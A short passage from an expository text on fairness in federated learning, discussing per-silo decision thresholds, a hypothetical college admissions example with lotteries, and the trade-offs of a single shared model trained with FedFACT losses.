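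Treating people differently by silo is more familiar, because banks have always set their own cut-offs. It becomes harder to justify when the difference exists only to balance the federation's totals. At the college, the solution that satisfies both requirements doesn't need to use applicants' sex. Department A accepts its 20 qualified applicants and 30 of the other 80 by lottery, while Department B refuses 30 of its 80 qualified applicants by lottery. A qualified applicant whom B refused would have been certain of a place in A. Once applicants know this, some will apply to A instead, which changes the group shares that the solution depends on.

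A single shared model that receives neither the sex nor the silo avoids both objections, and Zhang and colleagues show that FedFACT's training losses suit such a model too. But it is the least able to satisfy many limits at once, because it must give the same answer to everyone with the same features. It cannot correct A and B separately unless an applicant's features reveal the department. In that case it can treat the departments differently, and an applicant whom B refused would have the same complaint.
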